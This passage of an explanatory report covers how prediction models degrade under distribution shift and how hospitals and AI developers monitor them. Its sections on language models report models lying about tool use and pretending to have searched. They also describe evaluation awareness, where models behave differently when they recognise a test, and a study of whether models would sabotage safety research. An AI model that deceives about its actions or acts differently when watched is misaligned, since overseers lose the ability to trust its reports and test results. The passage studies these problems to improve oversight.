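where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. With a slope below 1, the predictions are too extreme. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.58, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 78%, and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 22%.

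| | Random held-out set | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 278 | 152 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Calibration slope (95% interval) | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.22) | 0.58 (0.45 to 0.79) |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Share with the outcome | 53% | 51% |
| Share with a predicted risk of 50% or more | 55% | 70% |

(The last row follows from the reported sensitivity and specificity.) The model still ranked the later patients well, but its probabilities were too extreme and, on average, too high. Neither the outcome nor any of the six predictors differed significantly between the 928 earlier patients and the 152 later ones, so comparing the two groups did not reveal the problem.

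The slope of 1.05 in the 278 held-out patients is evidence against overfitting as the explanation. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training patients, so its predictions are too extreme for new patients, including held-out ones, and the slope is usually below 1. The model could still have learned relationships that held only until March 2024. A random split would not reveal this, because the held-out patients came from the same months. That would be a change in P(Y|X) rather than overfitting in the ordinary sense.

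The later sample is also small, with 77 patients who had the outcome and 75 who did not. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 of each. The small sample makes the slope imprecise, but even the upper end of its interval, 0.79, is well below 1. The sample size better explains why the patients looked the same. With 928 patients in one group and 152 in the other, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change in a common yes-or-no predictor only if the change is at least about 12 percentage points.

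The shares in the last row of the table are evidence that the patients did change. The model's score depends only on the six predictors, so if their joint distribution had stayed the same, about 55% of the later patients would have had a predicted risk of 50% or more. The actual share was 70%, and chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 400. Perhaps certain combinations of predictors became more common, such as esmolol with a long operation, although no single predictor changed much. Or something may have gone wrong when the researchers processed the later data.

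The relation between the predictors and thirst probably changed too. In the held-out set, 84% of the patients above the 50% threshold were thirsty, as were 16% of those below it. If those rates had held, 63% of the later patients would have been thirsty, but only 51% were. Zhan and colleagues don't identify a cause. However, they enrolled about 62 patients a month in the first period and 30 a month in the second, supposedly taking every eligible patient under the same criteria, so something that none of the six predictors recorded may have changed who entered the study.

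A second temporal validation had more obvious warning signs. Güneysu and Benk Ayaz (2026), in *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, used referral notes to predict six kinds of decision by child psychiatrists at a Turkish hospital, such as whether to plan a follow-up. They trained on 447 patients from 2013 to 2019 and tested on 209 from 2022 to 2025. AUROC in the later period was only 0.53 for psychosocial management and 0.59 for ordering further assessment. The mix of referring departments and the frequency of several decisions had changed substantially. The psychiatrists may also have changed, but Güneysu and Benk Ayaz could not check because the data did not include who had seen each patient.

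### Another hospital

*External validation* tests a model at a site that contributed no training data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review in *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*, covers 572 studies of models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of them (14.7%) included an external validation. On average, AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospitals. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. Individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

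The average loss is less informative for the hospital than it seems. Two American databases, MIMIC and eICU, supplied all the data in 36 of the 84 validated studies, so much of the evidence concerns transfer between those two. If researchers mostly validate the models they trust most, typical losses are larger than this average, though Rockenschaub and colleagues found no obvious sign of publication bias.

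They also had to rely on AUROC, which 82 of the 84 studies reported. As the first section showed, AUROC can fall while the predicted risks stay accurate, and it can stay the same while they become inaccurate. Cox, Wiersema and colleagues, in *External Validation of Mortality Prediction Models for Critical Illness*, found the second pattern when they tested intensive care models on patients from several centres: the models still ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. Many researchers would miss this problem because they never check calibration. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of 75 studies of sepsis patients in intensive care, found that 64 reported an AUROC or a similar measure, but only 38 reported calibration.

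A hospital that plans to use a model only on its own patients can learn more by testing it on its own most recent year of data than on data from another hospital. The other hospital may differ in its patients, treatments and codes at once, so a model that fails there may still work at the first hospital. But if the model succeeds there, it probably doesn't depend on local habits, such as ordering night-time blood tests only for patients who worry the staff. That is some evidence that the model would still work if those habits changed.

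### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live patient data, but nobody treating those patients sees its predictions. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto uses such trials before letting staff act on a model.

Live data can differ from old records of the same events. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 14:00 and types it into the record at 16:30. The archive lists the reading at 14:00, so a researcher testing a prediction for 15:00 will include it, even though a model running on the ward at 15:00 would not have it yet. Temporal validation has the same problem because it also uses archived records. Yan and colleagues avoid this error by using the time of entry instead of the time of measurement. A silent trial can reveal similar errors that nobody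 thought of.

The trial also shows how many alerts staff would have to answer. In a hypothetical project that Yan and colleagues describe, a low threshold gives about 49 alerts a month and catches 75% of cases, while a higher one gives 7 alerts and catches 19%. Those figures come from old records and can change. In the thirst study, the share of patients above the 50% threshold rose from 55% to 70%, which would have meant over a quarter more alerts for the same number of patients.

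The length of a trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. The hospital admits about 55 patients a day, of whom between two and three deteriorate. To estimate the ratio of actual to predicted deteriorations to within 10%, it needs about 365 deteriorations, which take nearly four and a half months to accumulate. It then has to wait two more days for the last outcomes. If the model predicted death within six months, that last wait would be six months.

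Only three of the 75 sepsis studies evaluated a model on patients as they arrived. Even a long silent trial does not measure the effects of showing doctors the scores. For that, the hospital would need the randomised experiment described earlier.

### Simulating the release of a language model

A hospital can run two models on the same patient, because the patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on which model is running. But chatbot users react to the answers they get. If a new model had answered the first message differently, the user's next message might have been different too. Old conversations are therefore only a partial guide to new ones.

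Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to work around this problem at OpenAI. They took real conversations with one model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the next model write the response. They then graded the responses automatically to measure how often they showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as encouraging self-harm or inventing search results. These rates were the forecasts for the new model. After its release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way.

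The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The three later models each have 20 forecasts, one per category, for a total of 60. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of it reflects stable differences between categories. Sexual content, for example, was many times as common as praise for extremism for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a forecast can score well just by getting such differences right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation computed from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2.

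A harder test is whether the simulation predicted which rates would rise and which would fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's usual evaluations, which use *adversarial* prompts, chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. These evaluations cover nine of the 20 categories. Across the three releases, the actual rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the prompts' six errors were in the extremism category, where the prompts elicited no violations from any model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the adversarial prompts in 16.

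For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a test of whether the simulation would beat a forecast of no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed counts. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This table gives some of its best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
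|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation underestimated its rate 21-fold, while a forecast of no change would have underestimated it about threefold. But only the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple.

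Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than last month's figures in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. But selecting the categories that changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. A developer who needs one expected rate for each category can't yet count on the simulation to beat last month's figures. The simulation is more useful for warning that a particular rate may be about to rise.

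The researchers also made some of their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against. In the final analysis, the simulation estimated rates better than the adversarial prompts did (p = 0.047), but because of the late corrections they don't treat this result as confirmatory. With the forecasts from before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

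### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because users start to send different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its *own* traffic. Write r(old) for the simulated rate with openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(new) for the rate with openings from GPT-5.4's. Then

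forecast / actual rate = [r(old) / r(new)] × [r(new) / actual rate]

The first ratio measures the effect of the changed conversations. The second measures the effect of the environment, since the model and the openings are the same in simulation and in use.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software generating the simulated responses and the software serving real users, which they have since fixed. The hospital would have a similar problem if it tested its model with readings that a live ward doesn't have yet. Neither error comes from a change in patients or users. But the extra simulation needs the new model's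 own traffic, so a developer can separate the two causes only after release.

An environment is much harder to imitate when the model edits files or calls other programs, because its next step depends on what those programs return. Running an unreleased model on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the programs' responses. They tested this on coding work by OpenAI's employees and had a third model pick the real session from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the second model had little context, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services.

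Changes in the conversations still matter, even if they caused less of the error here. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. OpenAI also updates its models' instructions during a release, so users aren't necessarily the cause of this variation. Either way, openings from the last few weeks before a release may give better forecasts than those from a longer period.

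Old conversations don't include the requests that people will make only because the new model can do more. Rare failures are also hard to find. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

All of this evidence comes from a developer studying its own product with its own graders. The data exclude business customers, employees, temporary chats, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Rates may differ in this traffic. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis on OpenAI's logs, but Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat was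 a usable substitute, but it also consists of conversations with OpenAI's models and may work less well for other companies' models.

### Evaluation awareness

The hospital's model gives a patient the same score in a test as on the ward if the readings are the same. A language model might behave differently in a test, because its input can contain clues that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is the ability to recognise such clues, whether or not the model mentions them.

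One can treat whether a model believes it is being tested as a hidden variable whose distribution differs between tests and use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it believes are tests and 5% of those it believes are real. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate will be about 1.0%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use will be 4.8%. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 1.0% more precisely. Tests can also overestimate misbehaviour, since a model may behave worse in a simulation because it infers that nothing there has real consequences.

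Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in ordinary evaluations with its behaviour in real use. They used a separate copy of the model to classify whole transcripts, and monitors to read the model's written reasoning.

| Measure | Traditional evaluations | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
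| Reasoning discusses how it is being overseen | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the production rates.

That comparison used an easier case than a real release, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and it might notice that the earlier answers don't sound like its own. Even the first row measures only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. A model may have this ability and never use it while working on a task.

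### Cues from the task and from the environment

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, distinguishes two sources of evaluation awareness. A model may suspect that it is being tested because of the *task*, for example if someone asks it to do something unusual and dangerous. It may also suspect this because of the *environment*, for example if a simulated user writes unnaturally or a program returns an obviously fake reply.

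A cue from the task is less of a problem, because it is also present when a real user requests the same task. If the mix of tasks is the same in tests and in use, the model will classify conversations as tests equally often in both, and its behaviour in tests will still be a fair guide. In OpenAI's study, many of the real conversations that the detector misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. An environmental cue, such as a fake reply, occurs only in tests, so it can make a model behave differently there than in use.

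Souly and colleagues used this distinction to check their own simulation, which tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants in an AI company. The simulation imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. To test its realism, the researchers collected records of their own staff using Claude Code, summarised the tasks and ran the same tasks in the simulation. Because the tasks were the same, any remaining cues had to come from the environment. The models were close to chance at telling the simulated sessions from the real ones, and the best was right 62% of the time.

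When the researchers gave the models opportunities for sabotage instead of ordinary work, the sessions still looked more like tests than real use did. The environment was the same, so the cues must have come mainly from the tasks. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models the high-stakes work in which these risks arise. But this means the test tasks differ from those in current use, so the condition that makes task cues harmless isn't met. The researchers found no sabotage in any of the four models. That result could still be a fair guide to how the models would behave if someone gave them such high-stakes work, though the researchers note that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident of not being caught.

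### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built *EvalDetectBench*, a public benchmark for this ability. They showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each transcript was a test. The best wording of the question for one model could be nearly useless for another, so they used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

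AUROC for recognising tests ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model tested scored highest, so the problem may grow. However, part of the score comes from the choice of transcripts, because about 76% of the evaluations were chats rather than sessions in which the model used tools, compared with 56% of the transcripts from real use. A rule that used only this difference and labelled every chat a test would score 0.60.

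They found that a model's estimate of whether a transcript came from a test depended on which model had written the answers in it, which bears directly on simulated deployment. In an experiment that used only transcripts from real use, the identity of the answering model explained 11.25% of the variation in these estimates, although it should have explained none. Every judge, including GPT and Gemini models, rated transcripts with answers by Claude models as most like real use.

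Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then had the model under test rewrite the end of a conversation, as simulated deployment does. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. The original writer still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, because its style remained in the earlier messages. The effect is probably smaller when GPT-5.4 continues a conversation begun by GPT-5.2, since the main contrast was between models from different companies. But an outside auditor testing a Claude model on WildChat would be using conversations written by OpenAI's models, and might get a different rate of evaluation awareness for that reason alone.

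The benchmark has the same limitation as OpenAI's detector, because it measures what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested. It also relies on honest answers, since a model that concealed its ability to recognise tests would score low. The researchers did not test for such concealment.

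## Monitoring a model in use

Once the model is in use, the hospital gets new evidence about whether the distribution has changed. Some of this evidence arrives with each patient, and some only after staff learn the patient's outcome.

| What to watch | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as ages and blood results | At once | Covariate shift, and label shift if it is large | A changed risk for patients with the same readings |
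| Missing and late values | At once | New record systems, new habits of ordering tests, faults in the data feed | Changes among patients whose records are complete |
| Predictions | At once | Changes in the inputs that affect the score | Changes that cancel out in the score, and a changed risk for patients with the same readings |
| Outcomes | After 48 hours at this hospital | Any loss of calibration or discrimination, given enough patients | The reason for the loss |

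Outcomes can reveal a change sooner than scores do, even though they arrive later. Suppose the virus from the first section doubles the deterioration rate. In an ordinary week the hospital admits 385 patients, of whom about 77 get a high score and 19 deteriorate. During the outbreak these numbers rise to about 87 and 39. The increase in high scores is only 1.2 times their normal weekly standard deviation, so it would not stand out, while the increase in deteriorations is 4.5 times their standard deviation. The hospital would probably notice the virus from one week's outcomes, even with a two-day wait for the last of them, but would need about five weeks of scores for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the model instead predicted death within six months, the scores would give the earlier warning.

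The effect of the early-antibiotics policy might be detectable only in patients' outcomes. The policy halves the risk for patients with a particular blood result, and the hospital sees about 17 of them a month. Even if it monitors this group separately, it needs about 64 of these patients for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in risk, which takes nearly four months. The two-day wait for each outcome adds little to that.

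### Four systems that nobody changed

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody retrained them or changed their inputs or alert thresholds during that time. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope for the validation before release, the first six months of use, and the remaining months.

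| System | What it predicts | Outcome known after | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1 to 3 days | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 3 to 14 days | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2 to 8 weeks | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from scans | 7 to 30 days | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

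System A's intercept also fell, from 0.02 to −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from a single equation, like the one in the thirst study, then the actual risk was later 41% for patients with a predicted risk of 50%, and 4% for patients with a predicted risk of 2%. A hospital that sent staff to everyone above a fixed predicted risk would have sent them to the wrong number of patients, even though the model still ranked patients fairly well.

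Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines earlier than discrimination. The calibration slope and AUROC are on different scales, so it is more informative to compare each fall with its own margin of error than with the other fall. Over the first three months, the average slope fell by 0.08 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.11) and AUROC fell by 0.01 (0.00 to 0.02), so the evidence of lost calibration was clearer at that stage. In System D, however, AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months, and this fall was about as clear as the one in its slope.

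Older studies found a similar pattern. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of methods for detecting decline, describes seven models of acute kidney injury that kept their discrimination for nine years while their calibration drifted. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on models of kidney injury and mortality, reports calibration drift with every modelling method. The models increasingly overestimated risk as the outcomes became rarer.

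### Missing data and patient mix

Kopanitsa also examined which other changes accompanied the loss of calibration. The figures below are standardised regression coefficients. A more negative coefficient means a rise in the indicator was associated with a larger fall in the calibration slope.

| Indicator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
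| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| How common the outcome was | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

In systems A and B, the missing values were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms staff had not finished. When Kopanitsa left out each system in turn, the data-flow indicators added 21 to 28 percentage points to the share of variation explained, and the patient indicators added 5 to 7.

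There are reasons to be careful with these associations. Missing data rose over the two years while calibration fell, and any two quantities that move steadily over the same period will be correlated. The pooled model includes time, which removes a straight-line trend but not other patterns the two might share. If the regressions used monthly values, as the main analyses did, each system supplied only 18 to 24 data points, and the published margins of roughly 0.07 to 0.14 look too narrow for so few. All four systems belong to one organisation, and because Kopanitsa anonymised them, nobody else can check what happened on the wards.

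Patient mix may still matter even though the coefficients for demographics are small. If a nursing home opened next door, the change in patients would matter even if the mix had been stable until then. Kopanitsa makes a similar point, and recommends using missing and late data as an early warning and outcomes as confirmation. That order suits systems C and D, whose outcomes take weeks to arrive. It also helps when doctors change the outcomes by acting on the scores. But the study does not report how many false alarms such a warning would raise.

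### Looking for harmful shifts without outcomes

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested an early warning of this kind on the records of 143,049 patients from general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They compared the model's *outputs* for old and new patients instead of testing each input for changes. This reduces 91 comparisons to one and ignores input changes that don't affect the predictions.

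The detector raised no alarm when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. It did react at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. After both changes, AUROC was about 0.12 lower for patients with respiratory diseases, and after the BNP change it was 0.26 lower for those with diseases of the nervous system. How often doctors ordered a test mattered more for the model than the switch to a new troponin test, although the new test might seem more worrying clinically.

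The length of the comparison period also mattered. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 pandemic as a single block, but with a moving window of 14 days they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

In a simulation on old records, they moved this window forward one day at a time over 18 months. An alarm threshold of p = 0.01 and samples of 1,000 encounters worked best for deciding when to retrain the model. A daily test at that threshold flags about five days in 18 months even if nothing changes, and the flags tend to come in runs because neighbouring windows share most of their patients. Subasri and colleagues warn that other hospitals would need their own settings. They also report that retraining after alarms raised AUROC by 0.44 compared with leaving the model alone. This is probably a misprint, because AUROC cannot exceed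 1 and the unchanged model would therefore have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, asked whether a measured shift in the data predicts a change in performance. They used MIMIC-IV records of more than 40,000 patients from 2008 to 2019. They estimated each year's input distribution and measured how far apart these distributions were. Then they trained models of hospital mortality on each year separately and tested every model on all 12 years. Finally, they clustered the years twice, once by their data and once by model performance.

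The two sortings agreed, with a significant association (p < 0.05). The main division fell when the hospital switched from the ICD-9 international diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10. Fernández-Narro and colleagues had already merged the old and new codes into common groups, much as the experts did for the 2008 change of record system, but the break was still visible.

The association is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other in most records, so both sortings will tend to produce an early block and a late block. If one sorting divided the years after 2015 and the other after 2014, the test would still give p = 0.01. The dates in the study are also accurate only to within a year. The safest reading is that one large, scheduled change affected both the data and the models. The result doesn't show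 that smaller shifts in the inputs would predict smaller losses.

### How often models decline

The most quoted figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which reports that model quality declined over time in 91% of cases. Each of the 128 cases pairs one of four types of model (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks) with one of 32 datasets.

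For each pairing, they simulated 20,000 releases. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random later time. They then divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error at the time of training. A ratio of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so the typical error is about 41% larger. Plotting this ratio against the time since training shows how the model's error changes as it gets older.

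The 91% is not the share of released models that fail, for several reasons:

- Of the 32 datasets, 15 concern flight delays at airports and 11 concern share prices. Only four come from medicine, and those are about waiting times for examinations, not patients' risks.
- The pairings are not independent. Four models that decline on the same share price count as four cases.
- The paper does not define how large a rise in error counted as a decline, and a small one may not matter to users.
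- Nobody retrained or repaired the simulated models, as the owner of a real one might.

Share prices are also an unusually hard test, because they behave much like a series with a unit root. A random forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price above the highest in that data. On the other hand, Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes, and such changes would have made the models decline faster.

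In a stationary process, a fixed model has the same average error at every age, once the new cases are far enough from the training period not to depend on it. If the error keeps rising, something in the distribution has changed, even if a graph of the outcomes looks steady. One paper therefore goes too far in arguing that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. But its results do show that the amount of drift is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated sharply, while ridge regression trained on the same data remained accurate throughout.

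Guan and colleagues describe a study closer to the hospital's situation. It used 1.83 million Maryland discharge records from 2016 to 2018 to follow four models that predicted, at emergency admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, then declined gradually. The records begin after American hospitals switched to ICD-10, so the study did not test the models across that change. Guan and colleagues list AUROC, accuracy, precision and recall as the study's measures, and none of these assesses calibration. The Maryland models could therefore have lost calibration as early as Kopanitsa's systems did without anyone noticing.

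The medical studies suggest that the hospital should check calibration within the first few months and should not take a year of stable AUROC as evidence that the predicted risks are still right. The hospital cannot use any of this evidence to estimate how often its model will fail.

### Shifts without harm and harm without shifts

Many changes in the inputs are harmless, like the new format for ward numbers, and testing many columns adds chance alarms. With 50 independent columns and a daily test of each at the 1% level, the hospital should expect an average of one false alarm every two days. Watching the predictions instead avoids many of these alarms, but a change in the predictions can be harmless too. When more patients over 80 arrive, the average score should rise, and the predicted risks may still be correct.

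A model can also become harmful without any visible shift in its inputs. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine. It would dangerously overestimate patients' risk of dying once most people had been vaccinated. If the model's inputs did not include vaccination records, the change could go unnoticed, because the patients' scans could look much as before. The remedy is to track the model's performance, but this requires someone to keep labelling new cases.

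Monitoring performance can't replace testing the inputs either. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that performance alone is a poor proxy for drift, and that whether a test detects drift depends heavily on the number of cases. A hospital that watches only its error rate may overlook a new kind of patient who is still too rare to affect the average.

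### Choosing an alarm threshold

Guan and colleagues write the usual rules as formulas. If the hospital knows the outcomes, it raises an alarm when performance falls more than a margin δ below its level at validation. If it doesn't, it raises one when the distance between the old and new distributions exceeds ε. The user has to choose δ and ε, with little help from published practice. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring, but thresholds for action were poorly standardised.

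The hospital can work out a threshold from what its mistakes cost. Let q be the chance that the model has declined this month, R the cost of a needless review, and M the cost of leaving a decline in place for another month, minus the cost of the review that would have caught it. A review is worth its cost when

P(data | decline) / P(data | no decline) > ((1 − q)/q) × (R/M)

The left side measures how much better a decline explains this month's data than no decline does. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the hospital doesn't need to estimate either one separately.

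Suppose the hospital uses the simplified model with two scores and is worried about a change that makes every patient's risk 30% higher than predicted. It admits about 1,667 patients a month, and the model predicts 83 deteriorations among them, with a standard deviation of 8.6. After the change, there would be 108 on average. If q is 2% and a missed month is ten times as bad as a needless review, the right side is (0.98/0.02) × (1/10) = 4.9, and the left side first exceeds this at 101 deteriorations. If a missed month is a hundred times as bad, the right side is 0.49 and the threshold drops to 94.

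The table compares these thresholds with a stricter one. Its last two columns give the expected monthly cost, where 1 is the cost of a needless review.

| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a decline | Cost if M = 10 | Cost if M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 12% | 6% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 2% | 21% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 0.1% | 55% | 0.11 | 1.10 |

With a threshold of 94, only about one alarm in seven would be real. That threshold is still the right choice if a missed month costs a hundred times as much as a review. It becomes wrong if staff get used to false alarms and stop responding, because then the alarm no longer prevents the cost M.

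The calculation assumes that patients deteriorate independently. If outbreaks raise the monthly standard deviation from 8.6 to 12, a threshold of 101 gives a false alarm in about 8% of months instead of 2%. The hospital should therefore use the variation it saw in past months to set the threshold. The threshold is designed for a 30% rise in risk, and would catch a 10% rise in only about one month in six. A sequential test that accumulates evidence from month to month works better for small, lasting declines.

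An inexpensive first check lowers the threshold, just as a costly miss does. If someone can rule out most false alarms for a tenth of the cost of a full review, R falls tenfold and the threshold for that first check drops from 101 to 94. A low threshold also makes sense for missing data, because the first response may be only a phone call to ask whether the laboratory's results are reaching the model.

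## Finding the cause of a decline and choosing a remedy

Suppose an alarm leads to a full review, and the hospital finds that its model's error rate has risen from 8% to 13%. The hospital needs some idea of the cause before it chooses a remedy. Retraining, the obvious response, is a waste of effort if a faulty connection is sending the model blank values, and some corrections improve predictions after one kind of shift but make them worse after another.

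### Dividing up the loss

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a rise in error among three possible causes: cases that were always hard for the model have become more frequent, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed, or the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in the sample.

The hospital can compare old and new error rates only for kinds of patient that occur in both periods. The method therefore constructs a *shared distribution*, in which a kind of patient is common only if it is common both in the source, p(x), and in the target, q(x):

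s(x) ∝ p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

When the nursing home opened, patients aged 80 or over rose from 20% to 40% of admissions. In the shared distribution they make up 28%. Suppose the model has also got worse within each age group, with its error rate rising from 6% to 9% for younger patients and from 16% to 19% for older ones.

| Share aged 80 or over | Error rates within age groups | Overall error | Change |
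|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (source) | Old | 8.0% | |
| 28% (shared) | Old | 8.8% | +0.8 |
| 28% (shared) | New | 11.8% | +3.0 |
| 40% (target) | New | 13.0% | +1.2 |

The first and last steps change only the mix of patients, and the middle step changes only the error rates. Three of the five points therefore come from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. The other two come from the nursing home's effect on the mix of patients. Cai and colleagues concede that the split between the first and last steps is somewhat arbitrary.

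When there are many inputs, the hospital can train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones in an equal mix of the two. The hospital then weights each old case by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case by the probability that it is old. These weights lie between 0 and 1, so a few cases are less likely to dominate the estimate than they are with importance weighting.

The method needs outcomes for some of the new patients and overlap between the two groups. It works only for measures that are averages over individual cases, such as the error rate. The hospital could not divide up a fall in AUROC this way, because AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients.

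### From West Virginia to Maryland

Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data from 2018. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, deliberately leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so education became a hidden variable with a different distribution in each state. The model's accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

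The first row of this table splits that loss into its three parts, in percentage points of accuracy. The other rows come from further experiments in the same paper.

| Experiment | More hard cases | Changed relation | Rare or absent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
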